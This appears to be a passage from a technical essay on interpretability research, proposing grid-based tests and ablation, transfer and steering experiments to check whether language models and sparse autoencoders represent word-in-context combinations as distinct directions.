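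In a test on simulated activations with known interactions, the method estimated a true share of 4.8% as 4.95% with 24 occurrences per cell. When the true interaction was zero, one simulation in 20 still gave a share above 6.4% with 10 occurrences per cell. With 100 occurrences per cell, one in 20 gave a share above 0.8%. Detecting an interaction of a few percent therefore requires far more than ten occurrences per cell.

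Both methods assume that the occurrences are independent. Two hundred examples of "the" from five textbooks share authors and subjects, so they contain less information than 200 examples from separate documents. If they contained only as much information as 50 independent examples, the noise would be 68.4 instead of 17.1. Either taking one example per document or keeping each document within one half of the split avoids this problem.

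A few dimensions of a transformer's activations often have much larger values than the rest and could dominate the result, so Houghton and colleagues divided every dimension by its standard deviation. In the largest Pythia model, the interaction's share was 24.2% with this adjustment and 23.8% without it. But the measured overlap between the word and class components was about four times as large without it, so conclusions about direction are more sensitive to these dimensions than conclusions about size.

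### The share that depends on context

Suppose that the corrected word component in the worked example is 6,000 and the context component is 900. The total is then 7,200.

| Component | Sum of squares | Share of the total | Share of context-dependent variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 6,000 | 83% | |
| Context | 900 | 13% | 75% |
| Interaction | 300 | 4% | 25% |

The interaction could matter even though it is only 4% of the total, because the total mostly comes from differences between words, such as "the" and "of", that exist in every context. Choosing words that differ more from each other would raise the 6,000 and lower the 4% without changing how the model treats contexts.

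The last column leaves out these differences. It shows that when a word moves between contexts, a quarter of the resulting change is specific to that word.

This share also has clearer benchmarks, since it is zero for a pure sum and 95% for a pure local code with 20 words. A model could also have one direction for "the" everywhere and an unrelated extra direction for "the" in each context. If the context component were 16 instead of 900, for instance, the interaction would still be only about 5% of the total, but it would be 95% of the context-dependent variation. The model would look like a nearly pure sum if judged by the share of the total, even though almost everything it did with context was specific to the word.

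Houghton and colleagues' results look different by this measure. Their figures for the six models imply that the interaction makes up 59% to 75% of the variation that depends on whether a word is a noun or a verb. For subjects and objects, the range is 48% to 63%. A pure local code would give about 98% or 99%, so these models seem far from both extremes.

The figures for parentheses could be much lower. Changing from noun to verb alters the meanings of "walk" and "play" in different ways, but there is less reason to expect parentheses to affect "the" and "of" differently.

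Neither share includes variation within cells. In the worked example, single activations have a total variance of 150, of which 90 is between cells and 60 is within them. The interaction contributes 3.75, or 2.5%. Houghton and colleagues estimate 2% to 8% for single activations in the deepest layer. Most of the remaining variation depends on the particular sentence. A sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct all of this variation, so representing the interaction accurately may reduce its training loss only slightly.

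### Interactions in different layers

The test should start with the input embeddings, before any layer has processed them. These can't depend on context, so an interaction there would mean that the cells contain different tokens or unmatched positions. Houghton and colleagues found an interaction share of less than 1% at this stage, and it grew with depth.

A large interaction in the last layers has more than one explanation. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* trained small transformers on sequences from a few artificial sources and tried to describe their activations as a sum of one term for the source and one for the current token. The sum fit well in most layers but poorly in the late ones.

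To find out why, they used a six-layer model's output logits to predict its activations. The logits accounted for about 5% of the variation that the source and token left unexplained in the first two layers, and 86% in the last layer. The researchers concluded that the activations departed from a sum in late layers because the model was computing its next-token prediction, not because the source and token genuinely interacted.

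For "the" in mathematics, that distinction is less clear. A sharper prediction is one of the main reasons a model might develop a combined direction, so an interaction that serves the prediction still counts. The logits also depend linearly on the last layer's output, so they were bound to explain much of it. But the result shows why researchers should measure several layers, since an interaction already present in the middle of the model would be harder to explain as preparation for predicting the next word.

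### Held-out cells and shared directions

If "the" in parentheses is left out of the grid, the sum can still predict its average activation from "the" in the other three contexts and the effect of parentheses on the other 19 words. In the worked example, predicting each cell from the same word's other contexts gives an average squared error of 26.7, ignoring noise. Adding the effect of the context reduces the error to 7.4.

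In a complete grid with one cell left out at a time, this adds no new information about the sum, because each error is just $w(t,c)$ multiplied by 1.4. Held-out cells are more useful when the prediction also includes the shared interactions described earlier, of the form $p(t)\,q(c)\,d$. If "the" and "a" share an extra direction for upcoming noun phrases in parentheses, the cells for "a" should help predict the missing cell for "the". An error well below 7.4 would then be evidence of sharing. If every pair had an unrelated direction, the extra terms would not help.

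Four contexts provide little data for this check. With one cell missing, only three are left for that word, and the fit uses some of the information in those three to estimate the word's own contribution. Adding headings, lists, footnotes and code comments as contexts would make the test stronger.

The rank of the interaction is a second check. Its maximum here is 19 × 3 = 57, far below the number of dimensions in most language models. An interaction of 300 could consist of three directions contributing about 100 each, or 57 contributing about 5 each. Noise adds an average of 0.3 per direction, though more to the largest. To avoid counting noise, a researcher could find the main directions in one half of the data and measure their contribution in the other half.

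A low rank can also come from a single exceptional word. If only "the" differed from the sum, the interaction would have rank at most three, one less than the number of contexts. The held-out cells help distinguish these cases, because a direction specific to "the" can't improve predictions for other words.

To study the interaction further, Houghton and colleagues removed each word's average and the shared noun-verb direction, then trained a separate probe for each word on what was left. In the largest Pythia model, the probes distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 94% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The remaining differences between a word's noun and verb uses are therefore consistent. But because each word had its own probe, the accuracy doesn't show whether different words use different directions.

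### Sorting the latents

Researchers can also use this grid to classify latents, instead of judging them by their strongest examples. For each latent, they would record the percentage of the 200 occurrences in each cell on which it is active. Reasonable starting thresholds would be "on" at 50% or more and "off" at 5% or less, with anything in between left unclassified. A token latent would then be on only in one row, a context latent only in one column, and a token-in-context latent only in a single cell.

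A latent might also be on for one word in every context except one. If a token-in-context latent is on for the word in that context, this is a sign of absorption.

Sampling error is small at these thresholds. A latent with a true rate of 50% would usually have a measured rate within about 7 percentage points of that. But the grid has only 20 words, so a latent classified as a token-in-context latent might also respond to words outside it. Checking the latent on ordinary text would catch this.

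Researchers can run this analysis on existing autoencoders. Chanin and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, which offers more than one width. *Tokenized SAEs* used public dictionaries of several widths that Bloom made for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small to study feature splitting.

Comparisons between widths should stay within one collection of autoencoders, because training methods differ between collections. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* found a 46-fold difference between Gemma and Llama autoencoders. The autoencoders should also have similar sparsity, since an apparent effect of width could otherwise be an effect of sparsity. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents were cleanest with 25 to 50 latents active per token in the first half of Gemma-2-2B, and with 50 to 100 in the second half.

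Since wider dictionaries should contain more token-in-context latents under either account, what matters more is what those latents add to the reconstruction.

### Comparing decoder directions with the interaction

The decoder direction of a merged latent should lie almost entirely within the word and context directions. If the latent also represents an interaction, part of its direction should lie outside them and point the same way as $w(t,c)$. The proposed test has three steps:

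1. Take the decoder direction of a token-in-context latent and remove everything that lies along the average activation and the word and context directions from the grid.
2. Remove the same directions from $w(t,c)$ for the latent's own cell.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two remainders.

In the earlier example with $u + v + w$, where $w$ has length 0.5, the decoder direction of a combined latent is $(u + v + w)/1.5$. If we know $u$ and $v$ exactly, removing them leaves a vector of length 0.33 that points along $w$. If the combination were only $u + v$, nothing would be left. A real autoencoder would always leave some remainder, because of imperfect training or other features that occur in the same texts. Finding a remainder is therefore weak evidence that the combination has a direction of its own, and we also have to check where the remainder points.

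A good baseline for the similarity is how well the remainder matches the interactions from other cells. The remainder for a latent active on "the" in parentheses should match $w$ for "the" in parentheses better than $w$ for "of" in parentheses or "the" in quotation marks. If it matches $w$ for "a" in parentheses equally well, the two words probably share an interaction. Random directions are a worse baseline. Two of them in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative, but unrelated vectors from a model can be much more alike because activations don't spread evenly over all directions, as Ethayarajh's example showed.

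Removing the word and context directions is also necessary because related latents are similar anyway. Bricken and colleagues found that latents in a cluster, such as those for Arabic script, have decoder directions separated by small angles. They suggest that these latents encourage similar next tokens and so produce similar neuron activations. Without this step, a high similarity might reflect only what related latents have in common.

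Cosine similarity can understate how much a latent contributes, as it did for Chanin and colleagues' latent for "short". The researcher should therefore also multiply the latent's average activation by the component of its decoder direction along $w$, and compare the result with the length of $w$.

The test has two other weaknesses. If the interaction occurs in only one cell, averaging over four contexts puts about a quarter of it into the estimated word direction. Removing that direction also removes part of the interaction, so the test is more likely to miss a real interaction than to find a false one. The comparison is also partly circular, because the autoencoder is trained on the same kind of activations that the grid uses to estimate $w$. A good match would show that the latent includes the model's interaction and is more than a merger of word and context, but the evidence that the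 interaction exists would still have to come from the grid.

### An autoencoder trained on pure sums

Even under a strict definition, some token-in-context latents may arise from merging alone. A researcher can estimate how many by training an identical autoencoder on artificial activations that contain no interaction between word and context. Unlike the shuffled-weights control, this control keeps the model's separate contributions for each.

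For each position in the training text, the artificial activation would be

$$x = \mu + a(t) + b(c) + e.$$

Here $e$ is the difference between a real activation from a randomly chosen cell and that cell's average. This keeps the amount of variation realistic but independent of the pair. The pairs must occur as often as they do in real text, because merging depends on frequency. Dictionary width, sparsity and training time should also stay the same.

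Suppose the autoencoder trained on real activations has 40 token-in-context latents. If the autoencoder trained on the additive artificial data also has about 40, merging is enough to explain the number. If it has only 5, most of the original latents depend on something missing from the artificial data, which could be the interaction. Chanin and colleagues' toy model with four known features was a small version of this control.

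But the artificial data are also simpler than real activations in other ways. If they contain fewer features, the autoencoder will have more spare latents and may merge more pairs. A second control would avoid this by subtracting the estimated $w(t,c)$ from the real activations wherever one of the 20 words occurs in one of the four contexts. Everything else would stay the same, including interactions that involve other words. The researcher could also add an interaction of known size to the artificial data to check that the alignment test can detect it.

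This control concerns only the autoencoder. The language model could form an interaction even if the text didn't require one. Some of the small networks that Houghton and colleagues trained on additive languages did so. Their method detected an interaction in 45% of the widest ReLU networks, compared with about 5% expected by chance. An interaction in a language model is therefore evidence about how the model represents a combination, but not necessarily about what it needed to learn.

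### Possible outcomes

| Interaction in the activations | Token-in-context latents | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero after correction | As common in the additive control | The model adds word and context, and the autoencoder merges them |
| Close to zero after correction | Much rarer in the additive control | The latents depend on something the grid misses, such as a narrower context |
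| Present only after layer normalisation | Remainders don't match $w$ | Rescaling creates the interaction, and the combination has no direction of its own |
| Present, with low rank, and helps to predict held-out cells | Remainders for several words match the same directions | The model adds word and context, plus extra directions that words share |
| Present, but mostly from one or two words | Remainders match $w$ for those words only | A few common words have combined directions, and the rest are close to a sum |
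| Most of the context-dependent variation, with high rank, and doesn't help to predict held-out cells | Each remainder matches its own cell best | The model uses something close to a local code for these pairs |
| Clearly present before normalisation | Remainders don't match $w$ | The model has an interaction, but these latents mainly merge word and context |

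## Testing whether the model uses the combination as one unit

Even if a grid like the one in the previous section reveals an interaction term $w$ for "the" in parentheses, later layers might not use it. If a layer reads the activation through a matrix $W$ and $Ww = 0$, then $W(x + w) = Wx$, where $x$ is the rest of the activation, so the interaction doesn't affect that layer's computation.

Later layers can also compute the combination from an activation that is only the sum of a word feature and a context feature, so the model's predictions may depend on the pair even when the activation has no separate direction for the pair.

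Editing the activation can distinguish these cases. In the earlier example, the log-odds of "Lagrangian" after "the" in physics are 2 higher than the separate contributions would give. If subtracting the interaction in layer 8 reduces this excess from 2 to 1.4, that interaction accounts for about 0.6 of it. Later layers must compute the remaining 1.4 from the separate parts or from other positions in the text.

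Three kinds of edit could help show whether the model uses the combination as one unit: removing the interaction, adding it to another word, and steering with one latent or with a sum of two. All three are proposals for words in context, though researchers have published related experiments on single latents.

### Removing the interaction

The researcher runs the model up to a chosen layer, replaces the activation $x$ at the word with $x - w(t,c)$, and runs the remaining layers as usual. This moves the average activation for "the" in parentheses to its additive prediction, $\mu + a(t) + b(c)$. Replacing $x$ with the additive prediction would also delete everything specific to the sentence.

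The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the next-token probabilities change:

$$D = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Here $P(y)$ is the probability of token $y$ before the edit, and $Q(y)$ is its probability afterwards. The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is measured in nats. If two words are equally likely and an edit changes the split to 40:60, the divergence is 0.02 nats. If the edit changes the split to 21:79, the divergence is 0.20 nats.

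Almost any edit changes the predictions a little, so the researcher also subtracts random vectors of the same length as $w$ for comparison. Suppose the random vectors give an average divergence of 0.015 nats. If removing the interaction gives 0.02, the model makes little use of it for the next token, but if it gives 0.20, later layers probably use it. The lengths must match because, for small edits, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the length, so random vectors twice as long would give about 0.06.

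Random vectors are a lenient control, since many of them hardly affect the model. A stricter control subtracts the interaction terms of other cells, such as "of" in quotation marks, scaled to the same length. If subtracting those also gives 0.20, the model is sensitive to interaction terms in general and not to this pair's in particular.

The divergence can also be very small even when there is a real effect on a rare word. If "Lagrangian" has a probability of 1 in 1,000, lowering its logit by 2 gives a divergence of only about 0.001 nats. Before the experiment, the researcher should therefore choose some words that the pair ought to predict, and then measure their log-odds as well as the divergence. It is also useful to record the loss on the word that actually came next. If models combine features to improve their predictions, removing the interaction should increase that loss.

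If removing the interaction from one layer has little effect, the model may still use it, because later layers might rebuild it from the separate parts. The researcher can check by measuring the grid again a few layers after the edit. If the interaction has returned, the next step is to remove it from every later layer as well.

### Adding the interaction to another word

If removal has an effect, the researcher can take the interaction for "the" in parentheses and add it to "of" in parentheses. Suppose the interaction normally raises the log-odds of certain nouns by 0.6. An increase of 0.5 at "of" would mean that later layers respond to this direction whichever word is present, while an increase of only 0.05 would mean that its effect depends on "the" being there too.

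A successful transfer has two possible explanations. The direction might represent something that several words share, such as an upcoming noun phrase in parentheses, or it might occur only with "the" in normal text but still work when a researcher adds it elsewhere. Replacing the interaction for "the" with the one for "a", while leaving the word as "the", helps distinguish them. The table gives the change in log-odds expected under each explanation.

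| Edit | Several words share the direction | The direction belongs to this pair | The effect also needs the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the interaction from "the" | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Add it to "of" | about +0.5 | about +0.5 | about 0 |
| Replace it with the interaction for "a" | about 0 | about −0.6 | about −0.6 |

The transfer test is useful only at a layer with several non-linear layers after it. Just before the output, adding a vector has nearly the same effect on the logits at every word. In a one-layer model, the transfer would always succeed.

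Even ordinary latents have effects that vary between texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded the change in the logits each time. They used three autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. In all three, few latents produced changes that all lay along a single direction, as they would if the latent had one fixed effect.

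Latents connected with facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions, while latents involved in copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt had mostly diffuse effects. This is unsurprising because the word to copy is different each time. The two groups are hard to compare, though, because the researchers used different methods to select them, and chose thousands of latents for the facts but between 4 and 78 for each copying or rule task.

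Given these results, a different effect at "of" in the transfer test can show that the interaction is specific to "the" only if the difference is larger than the normal variation between sentences that contain "the" in parentheses.

### Steering with one latent or with a sum

A researcher could steer the model by adding the decoder direction of a latent for "the in physics" to its activations, then steer it with the sum of the directions for "the" and for physics instead, and compare the results.

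In the √2 construction, the merged latent and the sum have the same direction, so at equal strength they must have the same effect. If the latent also includes an interaction $w$, its direction, suitably scaled, adds $u+v+w$, whereas the sum adds $u+v$, so any difference in the output comes from $w$. With real latents, the researcher should first choose the weights that bring the sum as close as possible to the combined direction. Otherwise the outputs could differ just because one of the two pushes the model more strongly towards physics.

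Adding a direction for "the" to the activation at "some" mixes two words in a way that never occurs in real text, so it's cleaner to start from "the" in ordinary text and compare adding $v$ with adding $v + w$. Koromilas and colleagues' steering test with PolySAE can't replace this comparison because it left out the learned interaction.

The choice of latents could determine the result of the experiment. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that mainly capture patterns in the input from latents that have an understandable effect on the output. They found that latents rarely score highly on both, and that discarding those with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. Researchers usually identify a token-in-context latent from the text that activates it, so it could steer poorly even if the model uses the combination.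 A fair comparison needs word, context and combined latents with similar output scores.

### Checks in the one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues tested whether their latents had the effects that the labels suggest. To switch off the latent for Arabic script, they ran the model up to its MLP layer, subtracted the latent's contribution at every token and ran the rest of the model. In one short example, this made the model worse at predicting every Arabic token but better at predicting a full stop, which Arabic shares with other scripts. The effects were larger where the latent had been more active.

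They also pinned latents at high values while the model wrote. For the Arabic latent, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and held the latent at its highest observed value. They report that the generated text matched the labels of the latents they pinned.

These edits checked a simpler calculation, in which the researchers multiplied a latent's decoder direction by the model's output weights to see which tokens it promotes. That calculation could exaggerate a latent's importance, because the effect might be too small to matter or the latent might be active only where other parts of the model had already made those tokens very unlikely. Treating the rescaling step as linear might also be a poor approximation. Switching the latent off tests for all three problems at once, and the results agreed with the calculation.

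In a test of many more latents, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each latent from the texts that activated it. Claude then used only that description to judge whether the latent would promote particular tokens. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

The two latents for "pone", one from each of the one-layer models, show why it's better to measure probabilities than raw logits. Although they were active on almost the same tokens, their effects on the logits were negatively correlated. The full stop that comes next was the only token that both promoted strongly. The other tokens they affected were probably too unlikely for the difference to matter.

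These checks don't show that the model uses a word and its context as a unit, because switching off a latent for "the in mathematics" would remove the word, the context and any interaction between them at the same time.

### Reading effects from the weights

In deeper models, a latent can affect the next layer as well as the output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated both effects from the weights of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without running the models on any text. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the output weights to find the tokens it promotes. They also multiplied it by the weights of the next layer's attention heads that determine what a token attends to and how strongly later tokens attend to it.

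In the two Gemma models, about a quarter of the latents promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". The share was highest near the beginning and end of the network. In Llama, it rose from almost nothing in the first layers to more than half in the last. A list of promoted tokens is therefore little help in understanding what most latents do.

To check the predictions, Liu and Deng switched off up to 100 of the coherent latents in each of 16 layers. The median change in the logit of a latent's top token was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, but at most 0.13 for comparison latents without a coherent group. The median divergence over the whole vocabulary was between about 0.02 and 0.38 nats for the coherent latents and at most 0.005 nats for the comparison latents.

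Some of the difference between the coherent latents and the comparison latents could come from removing a longer vector for the coherent ones. Each edit removes the latent's decoder direction multiplied by its value. Each comparison latent was active at the same token as the coherent latent and had a decoder direction of similar length, but the researchers didn't match the values, and they tested each coherent latent at the token where it was most active. The random vectors in the removal test avoid this problem because they have the same length as the whole edit.

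The attention results suggest that the removal test could miss effects on later tokens. Liu and Deng identified latents expected to make a token attend to a few specific things, and switching these off changed the relevant head's attention far more than switching off comparison latents did. Other latents changed how much attention a token received from later tokens. An interaction for "the" in parentheses might also work this way, so that removing it has little effect on the prediction for the next word but a larger effect on the prediction of when the bracket closes. A researcher should therefore also record the predictions for the rest of the phrase.

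They also point out that a wide dictionary may split one vector between two latents, in which case switching off only one of them would understate how much the model uses the vector. Subtracting $w$ directly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the dictionary splits the vector.

### Latents that track a property without affecting the output

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found latents with excellent labels but no visible effect. They trained two-layer transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, and a simple fragment of English. They then trained autoencoders on the first layer's output.

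In the arithmetic model, one latent was active when the sequence needed exactly one more expression to be complete (correlation 0.97). The researchers fixed the latent at its maximum, at zero and at minus its maximum, expecting the model to write too few or too many expressions. It still wrote the correct number every time in the four examples they report. In the English model, one latent had a correlation of 0.985 with adjectives, but fixing it at 11 values barely changed the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences.

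Some of the bracket latents resemble token-in-context latents. One is active on all brackets at depth 0, but at depth 1 it is active only on the closing brackets and the first opening bracket, so it depends on both the token and its surroundings. Menon and colleagues report no result from fixing the values of the bracket latents, so we don't know whether the model uses them.

If one latent has no effect, that doesn't prove the model ignores the property, because other latents may carry the same information. Some of the autoencoders in the study did have several latents for a single part of speech. But the results do show that a correlation of 0.97 or more doesn't guarantee an effect, so a latent that neatly picks out "the" in physics isn't necessarily one the model uses.

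The researchers then tried to train latents that do have effects. For two tokens with latent values $z_1$ and $z_2$, they added the penalty

$$\big\lVert g(\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_2) - \lambda g(z_1) - (1-\lambda) g(z_2) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $g$ turns latent values into logits through the decoder and the rest of the model, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Mixing the latent values of two tokens should then mix their predictions in the same proportions. After this training, raising the latents for adjectives made nouns more common, as it should in a grammar where only a noun can follow an adjective. The share of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the effect became large.

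This remedy can't distinguish combined latents from separate ones. The decoder is linear apart from an offset, so mixing two lists of latent values gives the same result as mixing the two reconstructions. For a given pair of tokens, a dictionary with one latent for "the in physics" and a dictionary with separate latents for "the" and for physics therefore get the same penalty if they produce the same reconstructions. The method also found no interpretable latents for brackets or arithmetic, which the researchers attribute to its bias toward effects that bypass attention.

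### Activations the model never produces

The main objection to all these experiments is that an edited activation may be unlike any that the model normally produces, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how the model normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that edited activations often do differ from normal ones. They tested three standard editing methods, including adding an average difference between two conditions and substituting an autoencoder's reconstruction. With each method, the edited activations differed from the normal ones by more than two sets of normal activations differed from each other.

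They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs. The earlier two-by-two example shows how removing an interaction could activate such a pathway. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3 - 1.2)$.

| Word and text | Activation | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Of", plain text | (0, 0, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |
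| "The", plain text | (1, 0, 0) | −0.2 | 0 |
| "Of", parentheses | (0, 1, 0) | −0.2 | 0 |
| "The", parentheses | (1, 1, 0.5) | −0.2 | 0 |
| "The", parentheses, interaction removed | (1, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The neuron is inactive for all four normal combinations and active only after the edit. If it affects the output, the edit changes the predictions, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model normally uses the interaction.

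Using random vectors of the same length as a control partly addresses the objection, because they also push the activation out of its normal range. But they are unlikely to activate this particular neuron. Removing the interaction gradually is a better check. If later layers normally use the interaction, the log-odds should start to change as soon as the researcher subtracts a small part of it. The neuron in the table stays inactive until the researcher has subtracted a fifth of the interaction, so an effect that appears suddenly would be suspicious.

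A researcher can also measure how unusual the edited activation is. The comparison should use the normal spread of activations along $w$, because the total spread across all dimensions can make a large edit look small. In the worked grid from the previous section, a typical interaction has a length of about 1.9, while single activations typically lie about 7.7 from their cell's average. If that spread were even across 768 dimensions, it would be only about 0.28 in any one direction, and an edit of length 1.9 would be nearly seven times as large.

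The baseline also matters when the edit involves latents. Hoang and colleagues compared the reconstruction without a latent to the full reconstruction, not to the original activation. The difference then comes only from the latent, not the autoencoder's errors, although the model still receives an imperfect copy of the activation in both runs.

Grant and colleagues propose an extra training term that keeps edited activations closer to normal ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, it did so without making the edits less accurate, though they describe it as an initial step. The term adjusts a learned edit, so it doesn't directly apply to subtracting a fixed $w$.

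A further check uses normal text, without any edit. The interaction varies in strength across real occurrences of "the" in parentheses. If later layers use it, the model should give the expected nouns less probability where the interaction is weak. This evidence is only correlational, because those sentences will differ in other ways too, but it can't come from a pathway that normal text never activates.
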